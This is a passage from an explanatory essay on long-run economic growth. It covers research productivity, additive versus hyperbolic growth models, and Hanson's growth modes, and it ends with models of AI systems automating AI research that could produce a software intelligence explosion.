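Jones thinks the United States has been in such a transition. Income per person has grown about 2% a year since 1950. He attributes 0.5 percentage points of this to longer schooling, 0.2 to a larger share of people in work, 0.3 to better use of talent and other resources, and 0.7 to a larger share of workers in research. Population growth accounts for only 0.3 points. Every source except population growth has a ceiling. For example, lifespan limits years of schooling, and no more than 100% of workers can be researchers.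 Once those sources stop rising, growth in his model falls to about 0.3% a year.

He calls this a "back-of-the-envelope" exercise, and the 0.3% depends on his assumption that doubling the number of researchers eventually raises income per person by about 26%. Whatever the exact split, a country can grow almost exponentially for 150 years while using up sources of growth that cannot last.

### The burden of knowledge

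The ideas equation describes how fast ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that inventors take the easy ideas first. Another, proposed by the economist Benjamin Jones in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), is that newcomers have to learn what earlier researchers discovered before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, they must either train for longer or specialize more narrowly, and narrow specialists need larger teams. Jones found in US patent records that, over time, inventors were older when they first patented, worked in bigger teams and moved less often between fields.

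This argument complicates the view that accumulated knowledge can sustain exponential growth, because the knowledge that supplies material for new ideas also makes the frontier harder to reach. But people don't need to relearn everything they use. A programmer can write software without knowing how to make a transistor, and a good textbook can replace a hundred confusing papers. The burden grows only where new work requires understanding old work, rather than just using its results. The patent trends may also have other causes, such as longer schooling for reasons unrelated to research.

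### Measuring research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a given research effort still produces the same growth rate. It measures research productivity for the US economy as a whole and for individual products, industries and firms. It calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers.

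Moore's law is a well-known example of research becoming harder. The number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady 35% a year from the early 1970s, but the industry eventually needed more than 18 times as many researchers to maintain that pace, so research productivity fell by a factor of more than 18.

For the whole economy, they used total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labor and capital do not explain. TFP growth has been stable or falling since the 1930s, while research effort has risen enormously. Jones puts β at about 3 if λ is 1. One can estimate only the ratio of β to λ from such data, so β is lower if researchers often duplicate each other's work. The forecast for long-run growth doesn't change, because it depends on the same ratio.

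Wages are an imperfect guide because the average graduate may become less talented as more people go to college. The graduate wage would then understate how much more expensive a researcher of fixed ability has become. To allow for this, *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019) repeats the calculations with wages growing one percentage point faster each year. The table below shows some of the results. Its last column gives the factor by which the number of researchers has to rise to keep the growth rate constant after the level of technology doubles. This factor is 2^β if λ is 1.

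| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | Researchers needed after a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 | 5.7 times as many |
| Moore's law | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 | 3 times |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 6.4 | 84 times |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −6.3% | 5.5 | 45 times |
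| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −2.4% | 1.8 | 3.5 times |

Moore's law is the standard illustration of ideas getting harder to find, yet it has the lowest β in the table. Each doubling of chip density required only about 15% more researchers than the last, but density doubled about 20 times, so research productivity fell a long way. Crop yields roughly doubled once between 1960 and 2015, with a huge increase in research. A single β for all technology hides these large differences between fields.

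Drug research shows a similar decline in productivity. Research effort by drug companies rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, but the number of new drugs that US regulators approved each year showed little trend. New drugs per unit of effort fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007 and then partly recovered, for an overall fall by a factor of five. Bloom and colleagues admit that a count of drugs does not measure how useful each drug is. By one of their other measures, however, which uses a broader definition of research on cotton, research productivity rose 2.3% a year.

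The case studies found falling research productivity for chips, crops and individual firms, which counts against one explanation of the national figures. In the models used by defenders of constant research productivity, a growing economy has more and more product lines, and researchers spread out among them. Total research can then grow without any one product getting more attention, and without ideas for each product getting harder to find. The blog Nintil points to a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, who applied the same method to China and Germany and also found a decline.

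### Disputes about the measurements

Bad measurement may explain part of the decline. Jones suspects that official figures undercount research because they usually leave out the effort of starting a new kind of company. If people in 1930 did much of their inventing in workshops and garages, and companies later moved this work into laboratories, research has grown less than the figures suggest. But to eliminate even the smaller national decline in the table, the figures would have to overstate the growth of research by a factor of more than 30 over 85 years. Undercounting could therefore lower β, but it is unlikely to bring it to zero.

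Errors in measuring output might matter more. TFP includes everything that makes an economy more or less efficient, and Jones notes that it fell for two decades in Italy and Spain, though people there surely didn't lose knowledge. An essay in the magazine Asterisk explains that the method treats productivity growth as a direct function of the number of researchers. Any drag on productivity growth, including bad regulation or weak competition, will therefore look like a fall in research productivity. This problem is smaller for transistor density or crop yields, which measure technology more directly.

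Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* instead questions the benchmark. It asks why a fixed number of researchers should be expected to produce a constant percentage improvement, when 1% of a high level is a much bigger gain than 1% of a low one. If each researcher added the same absolute amount of technology forever, β would be 1, and Bloom and colleagues would record falling research productivity. For chips, β is 0.2, so absolute gains per researcher increased greatly. For the whole economy, however, β is well above 1, so even absolute gains seem to be getting harder. The benchmark affects how discouraging the results sound, but exponential growth still needs constant percentage gains.

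The most direct challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They linked 45 years of patents to records covering all US firms and examined separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. Patents per unit of research input rose. When a firm's patenting grew faster, its labor productivity also tended to grow faster, and this link stayed fairly steady. But firms' average growth, after accounting for patent growth, declined. The paper's 2025 version also reports little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting.

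If they are right, part of what Bloom and colleagues attribute to research comes from elsewhere in the economy. Coughter, writing for SSTI, an organization that promotes technology-based economic development, thinks the obstacles may be in commercialization, skills and the spread of new technology. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* concludes that, in that case, adding researchers would do less for growth than the Bloom results imply.

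But a patent is a legal claim, and its average technical content can change over 45 years. Companies can file more patents per researcher because patents have become more useful in lawsuits, or because they split one invention into several patents. The finding is also consistent with much of Jones's argument. Fort and colleagues link productivity growth to growth in the number of patents. If that link holds for the economy as a whole, steady productivity growth still requires an exponentially growing number of patents, and probably a growing research effort to produce them. Their results are good evidence that weak productivity growth has causes other than a shortage of ideas, but weaker evidence that a fixed research workforce could sustain exponential progress.

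### Growth by addition

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, doubts that TFP grows exponentially at all. He compares two simple rules for what happens to TFP each year:

exponential: A(t+1) = A(t)(1 + g)

additive: A(t+1) = A(t) + b

Under the additive rule, b stays constant as A rises. If TFP starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, its growth rate is 2% at first, 1% after 50 years and 0.67% after 100.

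Philippon fitted an exponential curve to US data from 1947 to 1983 and extended it to 2019, according to the newspaper column *Here’s the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*. The curve rose far above the actual figures, while a straight line stayed close to them. In *Additive Growth*, the blogger himaginary (2022) quotes Philippon's conclusion that US TFP has been linear for 90 years and that the additive model does better in every country with TFP data.

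In his account, living standards can still rise by larger amounts each year, because higher productivity encourages firms to invest in more capital. In a standard growth model where a third of income goes to capital, long-run output per worker is proportional to TFP raised to the power of 1.5. As TFP rises from 1 to 2 to 3, output per worker rises from 1 to 2.8 to 5.2. The gains grow, but the growth rate still declines toward zero.

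This result is more pessimistic than Jones's. If β is constant, exponential growth in research eventually produces exponential growth in technology. So if technology has risen by a fixed amount each year while research effort grew exponentially, β must have been increasing.

The main objection comes from a critique which found that exponentials fit better than straight lines over longer periods, cited by a commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to the critique, the better fit of straight lines in recent data has more to do with assumptions about random errors, such as whether shocks to productivity get larger as productivity rises.

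In *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), Callum Jones, Lopez-Salido and Philippon respond to part of this with a more formal statistical comparison. They start by assuming that the additive model is unlikely, and the US data still favor it. The additive model also better fits professional forecasts and TFP in other countries.

Over several centuries, though, Philippon's additive model needs breaks in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930, when the yearly increment changes. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can follow an exponential or even a faster curve quite closely. The model describes the stretches between breaks well but doesn't explain the breaks, so we can't use it to predict whether another one is coming. Philippon's evidence against constant exponential growth is good for the last few decades but much weaker for the long run.

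### Counting inventions and milestones

Other writers count important events instead of using economic data. In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner took more than 7,000 events from a published history of science and technology and compared their frequency with world population. Innovations per head peaked around 1873 and then declined. US patents per head peaked around 1915. He concluded that technology was approaching a physical or economic limit.

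Dividing by population creates much of this decline. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so if the number of important innovations each year had stayed the same, innovations per head would have fallen by over three quarters. Most of the additional people also lived in countries where few had the opportunity to do research. Historians' lists are also harder to compile for recent decades, because nobody yet knows which inventions will matter. A modern airliner counts as one event on these lists, although it contains thousands of improvements. Huebner's figures fit Jones's view that progress takes more and more people, but they don't show that technology is near a limit.

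Modis's S-curve has a similar weakness. His 28 milestones, which he compiled from many lists of major events, run from the Big Bang to the late 20th century. To turn dates into a measure of change, he assumed every milestone is equally important, and that importance equals the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so halving the gap doubles the implied change. On the S-curve he fitted, change is fastest near the end of the 20th century, and milestones should become rarer after that.

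An exponential and an S-curve look almost identical until the S-curve approaches its midpoint, so the case for a slowdown depends on the last few milestones, which are the hardest to judge. Modis assumes that all milestones are equally important, but this assumption has no independent support. If one recent milestone mattered twice as much as the others, the measured change at that point would double.

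People remember and record more events from the recent past than from the distant past, so a list of great events usually gets denser toward the year in which someone compiled it. A scholar in 1900 could have drawn a chart in which events crowded together just before that year. This bias undermines both Kurzweil's use of the milestones as evidence of acceleration and the curve that Modis fits to the same points. Milestone counts and Huebner's list are much weaker evidence than the measurements of chips, crops and drugs.

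### If the number of researchers stops growing

Jones's result matters more now because research effort is growing more slowly. The number of US researchers grew 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 but 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018, and across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Including China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, though some Chinese research went toward catching up with existing technology rather than extending it.

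Population will probably limit research effort eventually. A stable population needs slightly more than two births per woman, but fertility in 2015–2020 was 1.7 in high-income countries as a group and in China, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. If the share of people in research stops rising and population stays constant, technology continues to improve but its growth rate falls toward zero.

If the number of researchers *shrinks* at a constant rate η (eta), technology approaches a ceiling:

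A_max = A₀(1 + βg₀/(λη))^(1/β)

Here g₀ is the initial growth rate. If λ = 1, β = 3, technology initially grows 1% a year and the number of researchers falls 0.5% a year, the ceiling is 1.9 times the starting level. Under the most optimistic assumption, that ideas never get harder to find (β = 0), the ceiling is 7.4 times the starting level. Exponential growth therefore cannot continue if the research workforce keeps shrinking, even if the defenders of accumulated knowledge are right about everything else.

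Bringing more people into research could postpone this slowdown, but only until the untapped talent runs out. Jones estimates that the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people. As China, India and other countries develop, the number of researchers could rise three- to sevenfold, which in his model would eventually raise incomes by 44% to 91%. Women made up less than 12% of US inventors in 2016, and he cites an estimate that removing the barriers they face could raise annual growth over the next century by up to 0.3 percentage points.

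Better education does not solve the problem either. If each extra year of schooling makes researchers 5% more productive, their productivity stops rising once schooling stops getting longer. For education alone to sustain exponential growth, a student whose parents knew twice as much would have to learn twice as much per hour, and Jones sees essentially no evidence for that.

Research could also shift toward fields where ideas get harder to find only slowly. Chips, which have a low β, have improved for decades with a fairly modest increase in effort per doubling. The shift would help most if such fields made up a growing part of the economy, or if their products made research elsewhere easier.

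Technological progress can permanently escape Jones's result only if knowledge itself generates additional research effort. Suppose effective research effort rises in proportion to A^θ, where θ measures how strongly better technology expands it. The growth rate then stays constant only if λθ = β, and it accelerates if λθ is larger. With λ = 1 and β = 3, every doubling of technology would have to produce eight times as much research effort to keep the growth rate constant. Growing populations provide this feedback in Kremer's model, and machines that can do research might provide it in the future.

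## The case that growth has accelerated through history

For most of history, better technology may have generated the extra research effort that progress needs, because better farming fed more people and more people had more ideas. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas a doubling took many centuries in the farming era. Researchers who study this acceleration agree that growth is far faster now than in antiquity, but they disagree about how it sped up. Some fit a single curve on which the growth rate rises with the size of the population or economy. Others see a few long periods of exponential growth, with abrupt changes in the growth rate between them.

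### Von Foerster's formula

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, developed the 1960 model that predicted an infinite population by 2026. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different because they can communicate and work together against nature, so each person's prospects improve as numbers rise.

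In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, David Roodman (2020) explains how copying inventions can make growth accelerate. If two groups that ignore each other both grow 1% a year, their total also grows 1% a year, so exponential growth doesn't require interaction. If the groups copy each other's inventions, a larger total means more useful contacts, so the growth rate can rise with size.

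Von Foerster's group fitted this idea to estimates of world population over roughly 2,000 years and got

N(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. Because the exponent is almost 1, population doubles each time the remaining time halves, and the growth rate is about 1 divided by the number of years left. The formula gives 2.8 billion people in 1960, growing 1.5% a year. They put the date of infinite population at Friday, 13 November 2026, but TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster didn't believe it literally.

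### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

The formula describes acceleration without explaining in economic terms where it comes from. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derives it from two assumptions. One is that technology limits population, as Thomas Malthus argued. Suppose output is

Y = A p^α

where A is technology, p is population and α (alpha) is below 1, because more people on the same land add less and less output. Income per person is then A p^(α−1). If population always adjusts until income is at a fixed subsistence level ȳ, then

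p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

The quantity 1 − α is land's share of income. If it is one third, doubling technology lets the land support eight times as many people.

Kremer's other assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are. Since everyone can use an idea once somebody has it, technology's growth rate is proportional to population:

(dA/dt)/A = gp

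Here g is the inventiveness of each person. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

dp/dt = cp², with c = g/(1−α)

This is the growth equation with r = 2, and its solution is

p(t) = 1/(c(t* − t))

where t* is the date at which the formula becomes infinite. Kremer therefore gets nearly the same hyperbola as von Foerster from a theory of invention and food supply.

His population estimates go back a million years. The table shows some of them, with the growth rate over the following period.

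| Year | Population (millions) | Growth rate (% a year) | Growth rate per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 1.1 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.33 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 0.41 |

In Michael Kremer's data, world population rose about 750-fold from 10,000 BC to 1960, and its annual growth rate rose about 450-fold. Across the full series, each additional billion people was associated with an annual growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher. If that relationship had continued to hold after 1960, population would have become infinite around 2023.

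Kremer tests and rejects the possibility that accumulated knowledge caused the acceleration without population growth. To reproduce the population record on its own, knowledge would have to speed up its own growth with r at about 4. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, and with r = 4 its growth rate would have become eight times as high, which did not happen. Kremer also finds that, among societies with no technological contact, those that started with more land, and therefore more people, had faster technological change. If he is right, the long acceleration is evidence that knowledge and people reinforce each other, and offers little support for the idea that knowledge can accelerate by itself.

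### Acceleration when ideas get harder to find

Historical acceleration seems to conflict with the evidence that ideas get harder to find. Kremer's more general model shows how both can be true. If research follows the ideas equation and everyone takes part, population's growth rate is proportional to

p^(λ − βσ)

where σ (sigma) is land's share of income. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than βσ. With λ = 1 and σ = 1/3, the exponent is 2/3 if β is 1, and zero if β is 3, which makes growth exactly exponential. In that last case, each doubling of technology makes the next one eight times as hard but also feeds eight times as many people. If land's share is only 0.1, the exponent is still 0.7 with β at 3.

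Kremer combines the population record with recent growth in technology to get his own values, λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. A λ above 1 means that people make each other more inventive, perhaps because cities allow more contact and specialization. Jones assumes the opposite, that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The loop can accelerate under either assumption, but if researchers do duplicate each other's work, a slower rise in the difficulty of finding ideas is enough to stop the acceleration.

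Population may also not have been the only cause. In *Growth Over the Very Long Run*, Charles Jones simulates history with a similar loop but adds improvements in property rights, which let inventors keep more of the gains from their discoveries. These improvements come from outside the loop, so the timing of the Industrial Revolution could have depended partly on institutions.

### Roodman's curve for world output

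Roodman applies the same kind of curve to gross world product, the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. He thinks output measures the capacity to innovate better than a count of people does. In his model, with y for gross world product,

growth rate = s·y^B

where s sets the pace and B measures how strongly the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. This is the growth equation with r = 1 + B. For data since 10,000 BC, his preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. A doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46%, for example from 2% to 2.9% a year.

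The equation also shows how long growth would take to become infinite. With r = 1 + B, the general formula for the date of the singularity gives t* = 1/(sB·y₀^B), where y₀ is present output. Since the present growth rate is s·y₀^B,

time left = 1/(B × present growth rate)

Starting from 2% a year, the modeled growth rate becomes infinite after 50 years if B is 1 and after about 91 years if B is 0.55. With the lower value, the first doubling takes 29 years, the second 20 and the third 13.

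Several researchers fitted hyperbolas to long-run data before Roodman. One of them, the anthropologist Andrey Korotayev, arrived at a similar curve from population growth. In his models, income per person above subsistence rises in proportion to population, so total surplus output rises with the square of population. If population follows 1/(t* − t), this surplus follows 1/(t* − t)². Roodman's B would then be one half, close to his estimate of 0.55.

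### Why reinvestment can accelerate growth

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) illustrates the feedback with a simple economy that starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input triples from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. In the third generation, output grows 49-fold.

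Standard growth models, the best known of which is economist Robert Solow's, avoid this explosion because technology and labor grow in them at fixed rates that the rest of the economy cannot affect. When Roodman lets output feed back into every input, steady growth almost never occurs. He concludes that economists can explain acceleration more easily than constant growth.

Jones explains constant growth by a research workforce that grows steadily along with population. Roodman objects that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person grew at much the same pace throughout. Jones can reply that longer schooling and a rising share of researchers made up the difference, but these changes would have had to offset the decline quite closely for a long time.

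### Adding chance to history

A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky discoveries, so Roodman adds random shocks:

dy = (s·y^(1+B) + δy)dt + σ√(y·y^(1+B)) dW

Here δ (delta) is a constant rate of loss or gain, dW is a random step, and σ now sets the typical size of the shocks. The shocks have lasting effects because the size of the economy determines how fast it grows afterward. If people invent the wheel a thousand years earlier, later inventions tend to come sooner.

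He then simulates thousands of alternative histories, all starting from output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people living on $400 a year each). Among the 20 he plots, output explodes by 3000 BC in one and has not exploded by AD 5000 in others. The median year of explosion is 1527. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019 instead, the median year is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The model still has a singularity, but randomness makes its date uncertain.

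Roodman's date of 2047 for infinite output is earlier than recent growth suggests. World output grew about 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019. Starting from that rate, with B at 0.55, the formula for the time left gives about 50 years, which puts infinite output around 2069. Reaching it by 2047 without help from random shocks would have required growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. Roodman's date is based on the growth rate that all of history implies for an economy of today's size, so it assumes that growth will make up for the recent shortfall.

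Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite. New technology takes time to spread, and these delays alone would keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. In another simulation, he adds natural resources that sunlight replenishes and economic activity depletes. Output takes off about a thousand years sooner, but then collapses when the resources run out. He interprets the singularity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could surge or crash.

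### Hanson's growth modes

On Roodman's logarithmic chart, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from one long curve. The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) instead treats them as the main events. It describes two million years of world output as a few growth modes, each with its own constant growth rate.

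He began by adding several exponentials. Suppose an old sector of size 1,000 grows 0.1% a year and a new sector of size 1 grows 5% a year. The new sector catches up after 141 years. The overall growth rate rises from 0.1% a year at the start to 0.7% after a century and 4.7% after two centuries, although neither sector's growth rate changes.

Hanson looked for the starting sizes and growth rates that best matched the logarithms of 54 estimates of world output. He needed four exponentials, with doubling times of about 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The first two correspond to hunting and farming and the last to industry. The one with the 58-year doubling time had no obvious meaning and seemed only to smooth the start of the industrial era. He therefore tried a more flexible way of combining two modes, x and y:

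C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power a controls how suddenly one mode takes over from the other. At a = 1, the formula is a simple sum. A very large value gives an instant switch to the larger mode, and a value near zero makes the transition very slow. He could now fit the data with three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest | Growth in world output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
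| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 580-fold so far |

The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. The power a, which is higher for sharper transitions, was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the more gradual change to industry. Hanson thinks this difference makes sense because hunters and farmers competed for the same land, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better tools.

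The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years looks too short, since world output was doubling roughly every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He attributed the gap to a slow transition that was still under way, which implied that growth would keep speeding up. But the latest doubling, up to 2019, took 19 years, so growth has not yet moved toward the faster pace.

He later changed his mind about the farming transition. In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, he argues that it was about as smooth as the industrial one, citing archaeologists who found stone-tipped spears and settled villages much earlier than expected. He dates the acceleration in growth to about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago for farming and 1600 to 1900 for industry. The farming transition lasted far longer, but each took between a third and a half of the previous growth mode's doubling time. Both were therefore abrupt compared with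 the economy's previous pace, even if they seemed gradual to people living through them.

Hanson also needs to explain why the economy did not grow faster earlier. He suggests that a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. The new mode could then grow unnoticed inside the old economy. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled every 15 years since about 1750, when world output took around a century to double. A spreading network of scientific specialists might therefore have been the fast-growing core of the industrial economy.

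### What another transition would mean

Hanson calculates that if the next mode sped up growth by as much as earlier ones did, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At 2.3 weeks, output would multiply almost seven million times in a year. In his example, growth first rises noticeably in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. In the later blog post, he expects the economy to double every month or faster, after a transition of less than five years. If the transition took the same share of a 15-year doubling time as the earlier ones did of theirs, it would last about five or six years.

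The date is much less certain. Hanson assumes that a mode ends after a typical number of doublings. He gets dates from 1976 to 2120, depending on which past mode he compares and whether he counts doublings of the whole economy or only of the mode's own contribution to it. Two of these dates, 1976 and 1996, had passed before he finished the paper. The forecast also rests on only two transitions between economic modes, plus an earlier one from the growth of animal brains. In the December 2000 version, Hanson says that the pattern only "weakly suggests" another mode within a century. The history of growth modes is better evidence that such a transition is possible than it is for any particular doubling time.

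### Exponential modes and the breaks between them

Hanson's account partly supports the view that progress is exponential. Growth is exponential within each mode, so he would expect a century or two of steady growth. But defenders of exponential progress expect it to continue without a sharp break, and in Hanson's account the growth rate has twice risen more than a hundredfold.

A change that multiplies the growth rate by a hundred is not exponential growth, even if it happens gradually, so proponents of steady exponential growth cannot explain the breaks by arguing that the transitions were gradual. It fits their view better to treat farming and industry as new technologies that replaced exhausted ones. But if each technology follows an S-curve, the series forms an exponential only if the ratio between successive ceilings and the time between replacements both stay constant. Each of Hanson's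 modes multiplied output by a few hundred, but the time between replacements was not constant, since hunting dominated for about two million years and farming for about seven thousand.

An infinite series of such modes would take a finite time, so Hanson's model would lead to a singularity too. World output multiplied by about 480 in the hunting era, and the next mode grew about 250 times as fast. Roodman's equation produces this increase in the growth rate if B is about 0.9, and the same value produces the increase from farming to industry. The two models therefore describe a similar acceleration over the very long run. Their near-term predictions differ because the growth rate in Roodman's model rises whenever output does, while in Hanson's it can stay flat for a long time and then multiply within a few years. Hanson doesn't expect the series to continue forever. He thinks it is unclear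 how many faster modes could follow the next one, but very likely that growth would reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades.

### Where the population loop stopped working

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Von Foerster's formula implied growth of about 13% a year in 2019, but actual growth was about 1%. This reversal is part of the demographic transition, the change from high birth and death rates to low ones. Women averaged almost five children in the early 1950s and about two and a half by 2015–2020.

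Kremer's full model includes this change. In a larger population, technology improves faster, so population has to grow faster to keep income at subsistence. But population can grow only so fast, and once technology outpaces it, income per person rises. Above a certain income, families have fewer children as they get richer, partly because parents can earn more by working and often choose to invest in educating a few children. Technology continues to improve, but the improvements no longer lead to a larger population.

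As in Jones's model, growth slows if population stops rising and β is above zero. Feedback between population and technology could therefore have accelerated growth for thousands of years and still be unable to sustain exponential growth today.

In Roodman's illustrative numbers, whether growth accelerates depends on whether population responds to output. Capital, skills and population each have an exponent of 0.3 in his production formula. If all three rise in proportion to output, Y is proportional to A × Y^0.9, so output rises with the tenth power of technology. Research spending rises with output, so growth accelerates as long as β is below 10. Roodman adapts the figures of Bloom and colleagues to his model and gets a β of about 4. If population no longer responds to output but capital and skills still do, output rises with technology to the power of only 2.5, and growth slows down because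 β is above 2.5.

Machines that can do people's work could restore the missing link from output to labor, because an economy can produce more of them as output grows. If they could replace human labor completely, the limit on β in this example would return to 10, far above Roodman's estimate. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion. Hanson also mentions it as a candidate for the next growth mode, since computer hardware was already doubling every one to two years when he wrote. This loop could run much faster than the old one, which depended on children growing up.

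## The case that AI research could bring an abrupt acceleration

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind. Ord notes that the argument depends on each AI system building a more capable successor, a process AI researchers now call recursive self-improvement. Each round could be short, because a company can run many copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends.

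Good did not say how much better each machine would be than the last. If the first improvement is 10%, the second 5%, and each later one half the size of the one before, even an endless series of machines ends up only 21% better than the first. The philosopher David Chalmers addressed this in 2010 with his proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% better than its predecessor, a thousandfold improvement takes 73 generations. At one generation a year, this is ordinary growth of 10% a year and takes 73 years, but at one a month it takes about six years. Chalmers's premise therefore gives exponential growth per generation, and whether that amounts to an explosion depends on how long each generation takes.

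As evidence, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Skeptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. Thorstad also suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer, so the example is weak evidence about intelligence.

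Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the argument a mathematical form. In his model, intelligence (I) grows at a rate equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. If effort is proportional to I and recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom also considers recalcitrance that falls as 1/I, which gives dI/dt = kI² and a finite-time singularity. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

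Bostrom derives falling recalcitrance (the difficulty of making a system more intelligent) from two assumptions: capacity has doubled every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and better software, and design effort has stayed about constant. Thorstad replies that research effort on chips rose 18-fold and that transistor counts do not measure intelligence. These objections remove the main support for Bostrom's argument for hyperbolic growth, but growth can accelerate even when ideas are getting harder to find.

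### AI systems as researchers

Newer models start from the ideas equation and replace human researchers with AI systems. In Ord's notation, the amount of research labor is

L = CA

where C is the computing power that a company devotes to research. A is now the efficiency of its software, meaning how much AI research work each unit of computing power yields. Substituting this into the ideas equation gives

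dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, labor rises in proportion to A, so the returns parameter is again r = 1 + λ − β. When efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, because the added researchers' work then more than offsets the greater difficulty of finding ideas.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine this loop for software alone. They hold hardware constant because chips take a long time to design and manufacture, while better algorithms, training methods and data can improve AI on existing computers.

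Suppose that software efficiency is doubling every six months when AI systems take over the research, and that λ is 0.6. The future then depends on β:

| β | λ/β | r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten | Singularity in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 5.4 months | 25 days | 2.1 years | after 2.4 years |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 5.8 months | 3.1 months | 3.6 years | after 7.2 years |
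| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years | none |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 6.3 months | 16 months | 8.8 years | none |

The first doubling takes about the same time in every row, so an observer would need to watch several doublings to know whether growth was accelerating.

The table leaves out a possible jump in the growth rate at the start. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI systems can do all the research, companies could run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers. In the ideas equation with λ at 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers would multiply the growth rate by 1,000^0.6, or 63, and software would double every three days. With λ at 0.3, the growth rate would rise eightfold and software would double about every three weeks. This jump does not require λ to exceed β, but if λ is smaller than β, progress gradually slows down again afterwards.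 A doubling every three days is hard to believe, which suggests that the equation leaves out something important.

Ord points out that these formulas describe an explosion of labor rather than of intelligence, because A measures how efficiently AI systems can do research. He considers this something of a lower bound, since the systems could also work on making their successors smarter. But if a system cannot do some part of the research, neither can a million copies of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore models gains in efficiency and capability separately. In its model, a 1% gain in technology raises AI research work per unit of computing power by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. If people have to do 10% of the tasks and μ is 0.5, doubling the level of technology reduces their share to about 7%. Tom Davidson and Tom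 Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), also model a mix of human and AI labor in which the AI share grows.

### Estimating the returns to software research

Jones's long-run growth rate for technology, λn/β, offers a way to estimate the returns. Dividing it by n, the growth rate of research effort, gives

λ/β = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

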